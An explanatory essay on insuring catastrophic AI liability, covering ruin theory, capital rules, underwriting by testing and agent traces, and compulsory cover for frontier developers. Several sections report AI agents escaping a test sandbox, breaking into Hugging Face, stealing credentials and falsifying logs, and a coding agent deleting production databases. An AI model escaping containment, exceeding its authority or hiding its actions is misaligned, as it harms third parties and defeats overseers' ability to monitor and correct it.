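# Ruin theory and capital requirements for insuring catastrophic AI liability

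## How an insurer can fail and how capital rules limit the danger

Ruin theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics that studies how an insurer runs out of money. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded it with a doctoral thesis in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér brought the work to a wider public in the 1930s. The theory's central quantity is the ruin probability, the chance that an insurer's surplus ever falls below zero, or does so within a stated period. Surplus is starting capital plus premiums received minus claims paid. Regulators use a related idea when they set capital requirements, the minimum capital an insurer must hold to survive all but a very bad year.

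Ruin theory and capital requirements both need some estimate of how often losses occur and how large they get. Insurers have decades of claims to work from for car accidents and house fires. They have only a few years of lawsuits, a handful of alarming incidents and no catastrophe to work from for the legal liability of companies that build and use advanced AI. Some insurers think they can price the risk now and already sell cover. Some people want the law to make AI developers buy insurance, while others think no private insurer can cover the worst losses.

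### What a liability insurer promises

A liability policy covers harm that the policyholder does to other people. The insurer pays for the policyholder's legal defence and, up to a stated maximum, the damages a court awards or the settlement the parties reach. First-party insurance, which includes much cyber insurance, covers the policyholder's own losses. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), traditional cyber policies pay for ransoms, system recovery, forensic investigation, legal costs and the business a firm loses while its systems are down, with lost business commonly the largest item.

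Liability insurance is risky to run because the insurer collects the premium before it knows what claims will cost. It may not learn the cost for many years, because injuries take time to appear and lawsuits take time to finish. An insurer that has charged too little may sell several more years of cover at the same price before it finds out.

### Whom the victims of an AI accident could sue

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test of its AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision. The agents escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, found the credentials of Hugging Face users, and then spent days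 building tools to falsify the logs of their activity. About 1,200 agents traded messages on an improvised board, and 700 of them joined the attack without being told to.

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff in a case like this. If its own insurer had paid for the clean-up, that insurer could normally take over the claim and sue OpenAI for the money. There may be little to recover, since Claims Journal noted in late August that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage.

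OpenAI both developed the agents and ran them, but the developer and the firm running the agents are often separate companies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the episode to ask which policy should respond. Customers of a firm in that position would probably sue the deployer, the firm they had a contract with, and the deployer might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Contracts can settle in advance which of them bears the loss. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear someone else's losses.

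The person who uses the system may be liable too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 and is also criminally investigating the company over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A person who plans an attack with a chatbot's help is at fault but has little money, so victims have good reason to sue a company that supplied the chatbot and can pay.

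How far up they can reach depends on how courts treat harm that no human intended. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who expects the argument to depend on what the developers knew, how well they understood what could happen and what guardrails they had. The facts in the OpenAI case could help a plaintiff. Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack*, reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice the July attack until well after others had contained it.

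California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and objects that the public ends up paying to protect itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. That reply may help in court, but it should worry insurers, because if all the labs share the weakness, a company that insures several of them holds the same risk several times over. Insurers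 call this accumulation risk.

This suit would be hard for an insurer to value. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of, say, a million misled users. Liability policies also commonly exclude fines and the surrender of profits, so OpenAI could have to pay much of the bill itself however much cover it had bought.

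### Limits, layers and defendants who cannot pay

An insurance policy pays only up to a limit. Large companies usually need more cover than one insurer will offer, so they buy it in layers. One insurer or group of insurers covers each layer, which is the part of a loss between a starting amount, called the attachment point, and a higher amount.

Suppose a developer bears the first $10 million of any loss. One insurer covers the layer from $10 million to $50 million, and another covers the layer from $50 million to $200 million. A $120 million judgment costs the developer $10 million, the lower insurer $40 million and the upper insurer $70 million. A judgment of $1.5 billion exhausts both policies, and the developer owes the remaining $1.3 billion.

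The upper insurer may not want to risk $150 million on one customer. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For example, it could pass four fifths of its layer to a reinsurer, along with a share of the premium, and keep $30 million of exposure. The developer's claim is still against the upper insurer, which owes the full amount even if the reinsurer fails.

For losses above the top layer of insurance, victims depend on what the defendant owns. A defendant is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. A start-up worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of harm will pay at most $50 million, and the victims bear the rest. Because the start-up's owners know this in advance, they have little reason to buy cover beyond $50 million, which would mostly protect other people. They may also have too little reason to be careful.

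An ordinary insurer can pay a single wrongful-death claim of $10 million, a round number used here for illustration because actual awards vary widely. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was a much larger loss, and Sellers reported that the company's insurance did not fully pay for it. If a pandemic killed a million people and a court traced it to a developer's negligence, damages at $10 million a death would total $10 trillion. That is more than 600 times the size of the global cyber insurance market in 2025, which the reinsurer Munich Re estimated at nearly $15 billion.

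Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) reports that the company did not necessarily expect its policies to provide "sufficient coverage" for harm on that scale.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model

How much capital does an insurer need if it wants to keep its promises? The classical answer starts from a very simple picture of an insurance company. The company begins with capital u. Premiums flow in at a constant rate c per year. Claims arrive at random moments, λ of them per year on average, and each claim has a random size with average μ. The sizes are independent of one another and of the timing. After t years the surplus is

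U(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t))

where N(t) is the number of claims so far and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are their sizes. Drawn as a graph, the surplus climbs in a straight line and drops suddenly at each claim. Ruin happens at the first drop that takes it below zero. Actuaries write ψ(u) for the probability that this ever happens to a company that starts with capital u.

The premium rate c must exceed expected claims of λμ a year, a requirement actuaries call the net profit condition. They usually write c = (1 + θ)λμ, where the safety loading θ is the fraction by which the premium exceeds expected claims. With θ = 0.2, the insurer collects $120 for every $100 it expects to pay.

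In this model, an insurer with θ = 0 has a ruin probability of exactly 1, however much capital it starts with. Its premiums match claims only on average, and the swings around that average keep growing with time until its accumulated losses exceed its capital.

With a positive loading the surplus drifts upward, and ruin is a race between that drift and an early run of bad luck. Lundberg found a bound on the chance of losing it. Look at one cycle: the company waits a time T for the next claim, collects cT in premiums and then pays Y. Its net loss over the cycle is X = Y − cT, which is negative on average. Now find a positive number R for which the average value of e^(RX) equals exactly 1. This number is the adjustment coefficient. When it exists,

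ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The bound follows from tracking the quantity e^(−RU), where U is the surplus just after each claim. R is chosen so that the expected next value of this quantity always equals its present value, as in a fair game. The quantity starts at e^(−Ru) and never goes below zero. If ruin occurs, U is negative and the quantity exceeds 1. A fair game with that starting value and floor reaches 1 with probability at most e^(−Ru), just as a gambler with one dollar at a fair table has at most a 1% chance of turning it into a hundred.

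Each extra dollar of capital cuts the upper bound on the probability of ruin by the same proportion. This exponential decline is why insurance against ordinary accidents is a stable business.

### A worked example

The bound turns into an exact formula when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and the chance of larger ones falls away at a constant rate. R then equals θ/((1 + θ)μ). The exponential distribution also has no memory: however large a claim already is, the amount by which it may go on to exceed that size has the same average, μ. The shortfall at the moment of ruin therefore has average size μ whatever happened before, and this fixes the one quantity that the bound leaves open. The result is

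ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) · e^(−θu/((1 + θ)μ)).

An insurer with a 20% loading, meaning its premiums are 20% above expected claims, has an 83% probability of ruin if it starts with no capital. The probability falls to 16% with capital equal to 10 average claims and to 3% with 20. The insurer needs capital of about 31 average claims to reduce it to 0.5%, and each additional 14 or so cuts the probability by a factor of ten.

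A higher loading does some of the work of capital:

| Safety loading | Capital for a 0.5% chance of ultimate ruin, in average claims |
|---|---|
| 5% | 110 |
| 10% | 57 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 100% | 9 |

The rate λ does not appear in the formula. An insurer that doubles its number of similar policies doubles both premiums and claims, so any ruin happens sooner, but the probability of ruin stays the same.

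If the average claim is $10 million, an insurer with a 20% loading needs about $307 million in capital. That looks manageable because the model assumes that claim sizes follow an exponential distribution. With that average, the chance that any one claim reaches $1.5 billion is e^(−150), or about 7 × 10^(−66). Ruin in this model comes almost entirely from a run of fairly ordinary claims arriving close together.

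Malinovskii (2020), in *Value-at-Risk Substitute for Non-Ruin Capital Is Fallacious and Redundant*, calls the requirement that the adjustment coefficient exist a significant limitation, because it exists only if the chance of large losses falls at least exponentially fast. If the loss distribution has a heavy tail, so that a single loss can dominate the total, the coefficient does not exist and Lundberg's bound on the probability of ruin does not apply.

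Policy limits partly solve the problem of heavy-tailed losses. If an insurer never pays more than $150 million on a claim, however severe the accident, the bound on its probability of ruin holds again, as long as claims are independent and premiums exceed their average cost. The developer bears losses above the limit, and victims or taxpayers bear whatever the developer's assets can't cover. Limits protect the insurer much less when one event triggers many policies on the same day, a case the model excludes by assuming that claims arrive one at a time.

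### Ruin over a lifetime and the one-year test

Regulators set capital requirements without asking insurers to calculate the ruin probability ψ(u). The European Union's Solvency II rules use Value at Risk, the loss that an insurer exceeds only with a stated probability. The Solvency Capital Requirement is the Value at Risk at 99.5% over one year, so an insurer holding that much capital should have enough in all but 1 year in 200.

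Malinovskii points out that the EU directive describes this target in two incompatible ways. The operative article uses the one-year Value at Risk, while in the preamble the target is that ruin happens "no more often than once in every 200 cases". Value at Risk depends only on the balance at the end of the year, so an insurer whose surplus falls below zero in June and recovers by December passes the test, even though it would have been unable to pay its claims in June. Capital set by Value at Risk is therefore never higher than the capital needed to limit ruin during the year to the same probability, and it is often lower.

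Malinovskii works through an example with exponential claims, in which an insurer expects 200 claims in the year and charges no loading. The insurer needs capital equal to about 40 average claims to keep its chance of ruin within the year to 5%. The paper's approximation for Value at Risk at the same 5% level gives about 33.

The gap can be much wider. Apply the year-end test to the earlier insurer with its 20% loading and a 0.5% risk. If it expects 200 claims a year, it needs capital of about 14 average claims, against 31 for ultimate ruin. If it expects 2,000, it needs none: premiums bring in the equivalent of 2,400 average claims, and the total of claims would have to land more than six standard deviations above its mean to exceed that. The ultimate ruin formula still gives 31, because the danger comes early in the year, before the profits have built up. (Real supervisors also test investments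 and reserves, so no insurer actually gets away with zero.)

There is still a decent case for the shorter horizon. The ultimate ruin probability treats the premium as permanently fixed, while real insurers raise prices after a bad year, sell new shares or stop writing a line of business, and supervisors can step in. It also gives absurd results at low margins, since the required capital grows without limit as the loading approaches zero. Malinovskii, who also rejects Value at Risk, rejects this measure because a year of break-even pricing is common and "far from tragic", and argues for using the probability of ruin within the year.

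One year is a short period for judging the risk of rare disasters, though. Suppose the insurer with 200 expected claims also covers, without a policy limit, a catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would bankrupt it. The insurer's year-end capital requirement rises from about 14 times the average claim to about 16 times, whether the catastrophe would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. Over thirty years, the chance of the catastrophe happening is about 3%.

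## The case that insurers can price AI liability now

A policy limit leaves the catastrophic part of a loss outside the insurer's coverage, and the part it does cover can look like ordinary business. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have brought wrongful-death suits that could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. Liability insurers routinely handle claims of these sizes, and some think they can price this part of the risk today.

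Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, collect these cases and make the fullest argument for that view. They have a commercial interest in it. Cristian Trout, the lead author, and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout necessarily endorses every claim.

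The strongest argument for pricing AI liability now is that insurers already carry the risk. Proponents estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that did not mention AI and were not priced for it. An insurer that declines to price AI liability may therefore be covering it for free, unless it also excludes AI from each of those policies.

### Why claims history goes out of date

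An insurer entering a new market usually sells small limits, watches the claims come in, and raises its limits as its estimates improve. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, by the time a claim closes two years after an accident, new agents can finish tasks 64 times as long as the agent in the accident could. A firm may also buy a policy for a chatbot that answers questions and let it issue refunds six months later.

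AIUC built one index of publicly known AI incidents and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents doubled each year while usage grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The worst incidents, however, seem to be getting more expensive. An insurer relying on 2023 claims might therefore overestimate how often an agent causes harm and underestimate how much the harm costs. Trout and colleagues warn that the data behind the index are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

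Even so, an insurer that charges by a customer's revenue would have seen its claims double every year while its premiums barely changed. They recommend charging by AI usage instead, much as some motor insurers charge by distance driven.

### Test scores in place of claims

Their substitute for claims history is a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

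Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the agent is used, and exposure is how much the customer uses it. Severity is easier to estimate, because the legal cost is much the same whether a chatbot or an employee copies a protected text, and insurers have decades of cases involving employees.

To estimate the probability of failure, an evaluator runs the agent many times on the kind of work it will do for the customer and counts the failures. Another team attacks the agent, which insurers call red teaming, to find out how severe a failure could be, measured by the most sensitive data it will leak or the largest payment someone can trick it into making. These tests examine the system the customer runs now, whereas a claims table averages over systems that may no longer exist.

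Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customer-service agent holds two million conversations a year. Tests suggest that 1 in 100,000 leads to a claim, and claims average $5,000, so the expected cost is $100,000. The underwriter takes off 20% for good safeguards, then adds 50% because errors in finance cost more, then adds 10% for the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. The result is $132,000, and a profit margin of 15% of the premium brings the premium to about $155,000. In ruin theory, this margin is a safety loading of about 18%, before the cost of testing.

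The system factor covers features whose effect on losses is hard to measure, such as whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them, and whether a person checks its work. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Insurers could count a safeguard twice, since a good filter already lowers the failure rate in the tests.

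If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing that the bank's agent fails no more than once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 clean trials, which a computer can run. But suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and happens once in a billion conversations, or once every 500 years at this bank. Showing that it happens no more often than that would take about three billion clean trials, all realistic enough that the failure could occur. Insurers can therefore use testing to price common, modest failures much better than rare, enormous ones.

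Trout and colleagues also want evaluators to repeat the tests about every three months and audit all the customer's controls once a year. A customer that fails would get time to fix the problem, and would pay more or lose its cover if it didn't. They expect this to be laborious at first and too expensive for many small firms. They hope model suppliers will later send insurers usage records showing which model version a customer runs, whether it has switched off the content filters, and how often its agents move money or change files. Insurers could then learn of a model change without waiting for the policy to come up for renewal.

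Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance, where continuous scanning of customers' systems has partly replaced annual questionnaires, as evidence that underwriting of this kind reduces losses. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quartiles in the share of premiums paid out as claims grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They interpret the gap as a sign of skill, but the quartiles are ranked by results, so some gap would appear even if every insurer were equally good, and it would tend to widen in a bad year.

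They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. That is better evidence, although firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

### Pricing from recorded behaviour

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes pricing what agents do on the job. The insured unit is one customer's task together with its trace, the log of the agent's actions and messages during that task, because the same command can be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a bank's live database.

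Their program sorts each action in the log by type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly any loss would trace back to it. The score for how hard it is to undo multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The task's overall score blends the average action with the worst ones, and a simple curve turns that into a claim probability, p. The customer's type and the assets at stake give the size of the loss, S. The expected claim is

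L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where v is a discount for how well the record ties the loss to the agent, ρ is the share the customer keeps, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. Take a task with a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, a v of 0.8, a customer share of 10%, a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. The loss above the deductible is $450,000, the limit cuts it to $250,000, and the expected claim is $3,600. The premium is then

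P = (1 + θ) · E[L] + λ · CVaR₉₅(L)

where θ is the safety loading and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The factor λ sets how much customers pay towards those bad cases.

Xu and colleagues tested pricing by trace on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real coding-agent runs from the SWE-smith collection. On the simulated tasks, charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing by trace missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000. Overcharged customers leave, and the insurer then has to raise its price for those who stay.

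The improvement is smaller than it looks. No insurer has closed claims on AI agents, so the researchers used their own rules to set the "true" losses and anchored the dollar amounts to 31 public cases. A flat price that overcharges by $17,000 must itself exceed $17,000, and nobody would pay that to insure one routine task. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels they checked, but Xu and colleagues say this supports the labelling and not the amounts. Trace pricing also used the record of what the agent did on the task being priced, while a real insurer must quote before the agent starts and can only use traces of similar past tasks.

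The score is a modest predictor of failure. On 5,000 real coding runs, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The runs had no paying customers, so the researchers assigned them customer types and assets. Only 41 of the 1,000 runs represented financial firms, the group with the largest losses. When the researchers calibrated the prices without those 41 and then tested on them, trace pricing was still off by $1,890 a task, compared with $6,080 for the flat price.

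Traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. When the program used the score to decide which tasks a person should review, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases on the real coding runs fell by 72%. Reviewers had to look at 19% of tasks, while a panel of AI judges gave the same protection but sent 51% to review.

Xu and colleagues estimated that premiums alone would cover a period's claims and administrative costs 24% of the time with λ at 0.3, and 80% of the time with λ at 1.0. Even at the higher value, an insurer aiming to survive all but 1 year in 200 would need a lot of capital to cover the shortfalls. Raising λ also drives customers away. At 1.0, only about half the simulated tasks were still worth insuring without human review or other controls, and about two thirds with them.

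The method covers only agents with a fixed job and fixed permissions, and excludes open-ended exploration and systems that set their own goals. One reason is that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so if that loss doubles while the traces explain no more than before, the insurer needs 16 times as many tasks. The method also requires accurate logs, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July spent days building tools to falsify theirs.

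### What buyers can get in late 2026

Insurers are already selling cover, though these methods are not yet mature. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists standalone AI liability policies from the reinsurer Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. AIUC sells cover with a technical standard and independent audits in which testers try to make the customer's agents fail, and Fortune (2025) reported that its prices depend on how safe the system proves to be.

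In January 2026 Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation for generative AI and autonomous agents, backed by the Lloyd's of London market. A later product pairs that policy with $10 million of cyber cover from Chaucer, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The two insurers agreed in advance how to divide a loss involving both a security breach and a misbehaving AI system, which could spare the customer a long dispute over which policy pays.

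Smaller firms have other choices. In March, HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, launched a policy that covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from a business's use of AI (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). By September, the insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

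Cowbell's policy for US businesses is broader but does not go on sale until January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes its trigger as an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or producing unsafe output. The policy can pay the customer's own costs, such as money an agent wrongly sent or a bill it ran up in an endless loop. It can also pay other people's claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage and, where the law allows, some fines and punitive damages.

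Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it raised $10 million in October. By the exponential formula in the previous section, with a 20% loading and a 0.5% chance of ultimate ruin, $10 million is enough capital for claims averaging about $325,000, if Harbor spends none of it on anything else.

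Trout and colleagues recommend what may be the most important exclusion, which would leave losses that start in the underlying model out of AI policies. Their reason is that a handful of companies supply most of the models, so one defect could reach thousands of policyholders. The exclusion protects the insurer, but the customer loses cover for a fault it can neither see nor fix. It is also hard to apply, because a claims adjuster may have to rerun the prompts on the bare model and inspect logs that many firms don't keep to tell a model's error from the customer's own mistake.

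### How earlier new risks turned out

*Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reported in October that Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, told investors insurers had dealt with emerging liabilities for 50 years and "there's a pretty good template to follow." He expects AI to bring exclusions in ordinary policies, separate AI cover and standards for certifying good practice. But those 50 years include asbestos claims, which arrived decades after insurers had sold the policies and brought Lloyd's close to collapse.

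Nuclear power is a better example of pricing without a claims history. Trout and colleagues report that insurers put the frequency of serious reactor accidents at about 1 in 400 years of reactor operation, while a US government study from the same era put it at 1 in 20,000. Later experience roughly matched the insurers' figure. But the insurers only had to get the frequency right, because the policy limit capped their losses. The private layer of US nuclear liability cover is still only about $500 million.

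Satellites come closest to AI in the speed of technical change. According to the FAA's *Update of the Space and Launch Insurance Industry* (1998), aviation insurers sold the first policies in the 1960s at low premiums, then lost heavily on a run of failed launches in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Some brokers hired space engineers to judge the rockets, much as AI underwriters now want to test agents, but many underwriters kept to traditional actuarial methods. More launches failed in the mid-1980s, and by 1986 the market's cumulative losses were close to $300 million. Premiums rose above 30% of the insured value, and some satellite owners went without insurance.

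The market then recovered, and the most that insurers would cover on a single launch rose from $150 million in 1987 to between $800 million and $1 billion in early 1998. They also insured rockets that had never flown. In January 1998 the satellite operator PanAmSat bought a $4 billion package that covered 18 satellites already in orbit and eight launches, including the first flight of the Delta 3 rocket. The Delta 3's predecessor, the Delta 2, had succeeded in nearly 99% of 73 launches. The first Delta 3 failed and destroyed its satellite. An AI underwriter faces the same problem whenever a customer replaces a well-tested model with its successor.

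So insurers can price a new technology on engineering judgment, as long as they can survive some large losses. The satellite insurance market made money every year from 2008 to 2017, but a single rocket failure in 2019 cost it $411.2 million and rates rose sharply, according to Commercial Risk's *Satellite insurance sees rates soar as losses grow*.

Most of the satellite cover was first-party insurance, though, which is much easier to price than liability. The parties agreed the value of a satellite before launch, so the insurer knew its largest possible loss. It also found out within half an hour whether the launch had failed. Liability cover was usually only $150 million to $200 million, and it cost 0.1% to 0.2% of that amount because launches rarely hurt anybody. A claim against an AI developer may take years to settle and has no agreed value beforehand.

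Cyber insurance is the type of insurance most similar to AI cover, and its record is less encouraging. Trout and colleagues report that after three decades insurers still pass about half of cyber premiums on to reinsurers. For businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of losses in an average breach. They blame these results on insurers keeping claims data to themselves and using inconsistent policy wording.

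### Billions in cover by 2030

Trout and colleagues predict that by 2030 a large business will be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover, in layers from many insurers. Their prediction is mainly about firms that build or use agents based on other companies' models. For catastrophes at the model developers, they look to mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds and governments.

The prediction depends on insurers cooperating in ways that cyber insurers mostly didn't. They would have to pool incident data, agree on what counts as an AI loss, accept common safety standards and persuade model suppliers to share usage records. Trout and colleagues admit that competition discourages this, because an insurer with private data can profit from knowing what its rivals don't. Cyber insurers formed their main data-sharing company only in 2021. The AI policies now on sale differ in what triggers them, so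 the market has started out much as the cyber market did.

Offering limits in the billions would also require very fast growth. Satellite insurers took 11 years to raise their largest limit about sixfold. AI insurers would have to raise theirs at least twentyfold in about four years, from $50 million to $1 billion or more. A tower that size needs many companies. In 1998 the largest single satellite insurer would risk no more than $120 million on one launch, and the six largest together offered $530 million, about half of the market's capacity. Satellite insurers could all look at the same launch record. AI insurers would need test results that they all trusted in the same way, and for now each one relies largely on its own.

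## The case for requiring developers to carry insurance

The AI insurance policies on sale in late 2026 are voluntary, and the largest pays at most $50 million. Developers that could never pay for a far bigger loss have little reason to ask for more cover. Some legal scholars and insurance specialists therefore want the law to require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to buy liability insurance.

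### What a $50 billion company has at stake

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The owners can lose at most $50 billion, so they bear $50 million of the expected loss, or 5%, and other people bear the remaining $950 million.

This affects how much the owners will spend on safety. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. It saves society an average of $500 million a year but saves the owners only $25 million, so owners who care only about money will turn it down.

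Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $20 billion of liability cover. After a $1 trillion accident, the insurer pays $20 billion and the developer pays $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. The insurer's expected claim is $20 million a year, which it passes on in the premium, so the developer faces $70 million a year of the expected cost. If the premium fell in line with the risk, the precaution would be worth $35 million a year to the owners, who would still turn it down. The precaution would pay for itself only if the cover reached $150 billion.

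The mandate also changes what victims can recover. An article in Lawfare, an online legal journal, puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion, which makes a useful middle case for the victims of the $50 billion developer:

| Total loss | Victims recover with no mandate | Victims recover with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $60 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |
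| $125 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In practice, victims would recover less from the company itself, because nobody would pay $50 billion for a developer that had just caused a catastrophe. For a $10 billion loss, the mandate only moves the cost from the developer to its insurer. That could make the developer less careful, unless its premium rises when it takes more risk.

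The mandate makes the most difference to small companies. A developer worth $1 billion that runs the same 1-in-1,000 risk faces an expected cost of $1 million, and having to buy $20 billion of cover would raise that to $21 million.

In practice the premium would be far more than $20 million. If the insurer set aside the full $20 billion and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone would cost $1 billion a year, though an insurer with many unrelated policies could hold less. A $1 billion charge would make any developer think hard about building the model, but it would do little to reward the precaution. Halving the chance of an accident would cut the expected claim by $10 million and might not change the cost of capital.

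### Insurers as safety inspectors

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) makes a case for compulsory cover that depends less on compensation than on who checks whether a developer is safe.

A popular proposal in American policy debates is for the government to license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete for developers' business. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to hire IVOs if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Connecticut passed a law this spring that lets a state agency approve up to five IVOs in a pilot.

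Weil objects that the developer chooses and pays the inspector. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop around for a generous rating. Governments could take away the licences of lenient inspectors, but they would need enough expertise to second-guess the inspectors' judgments. If governments had that expertise, they would have much less reason to rely on private inspectors.

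An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to insist on fixes. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the evaluation.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with backing from fire insurers who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a faulty toaster usually hurts the person who bought it. A frontier model may harm people who never bought anything from its developer. Car insurance is a closer comparison because it covers harm to strangers, and car insurers fund an institute that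 rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

Supporters of IVOs say these organisations would also be accountable. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July text of the FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this by requiring the regulator to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Weil expects this threat to influence IVOs less than the desire to attract paying clients. That seems right for losses an insurer can pay, because an IVO could lose its future fees, while the insurer could lose the whole policy limit.

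Weil concedes that this advantage disappears for the largest losses. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so a rare catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over hardly affects the premium, and insurers "would have no more at stake than a paid auditor". Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private pool of capital could cover. Compulsory insurance should therefore apply only to the harms that private capital can pay for, which Weil calls the "insurable layer".

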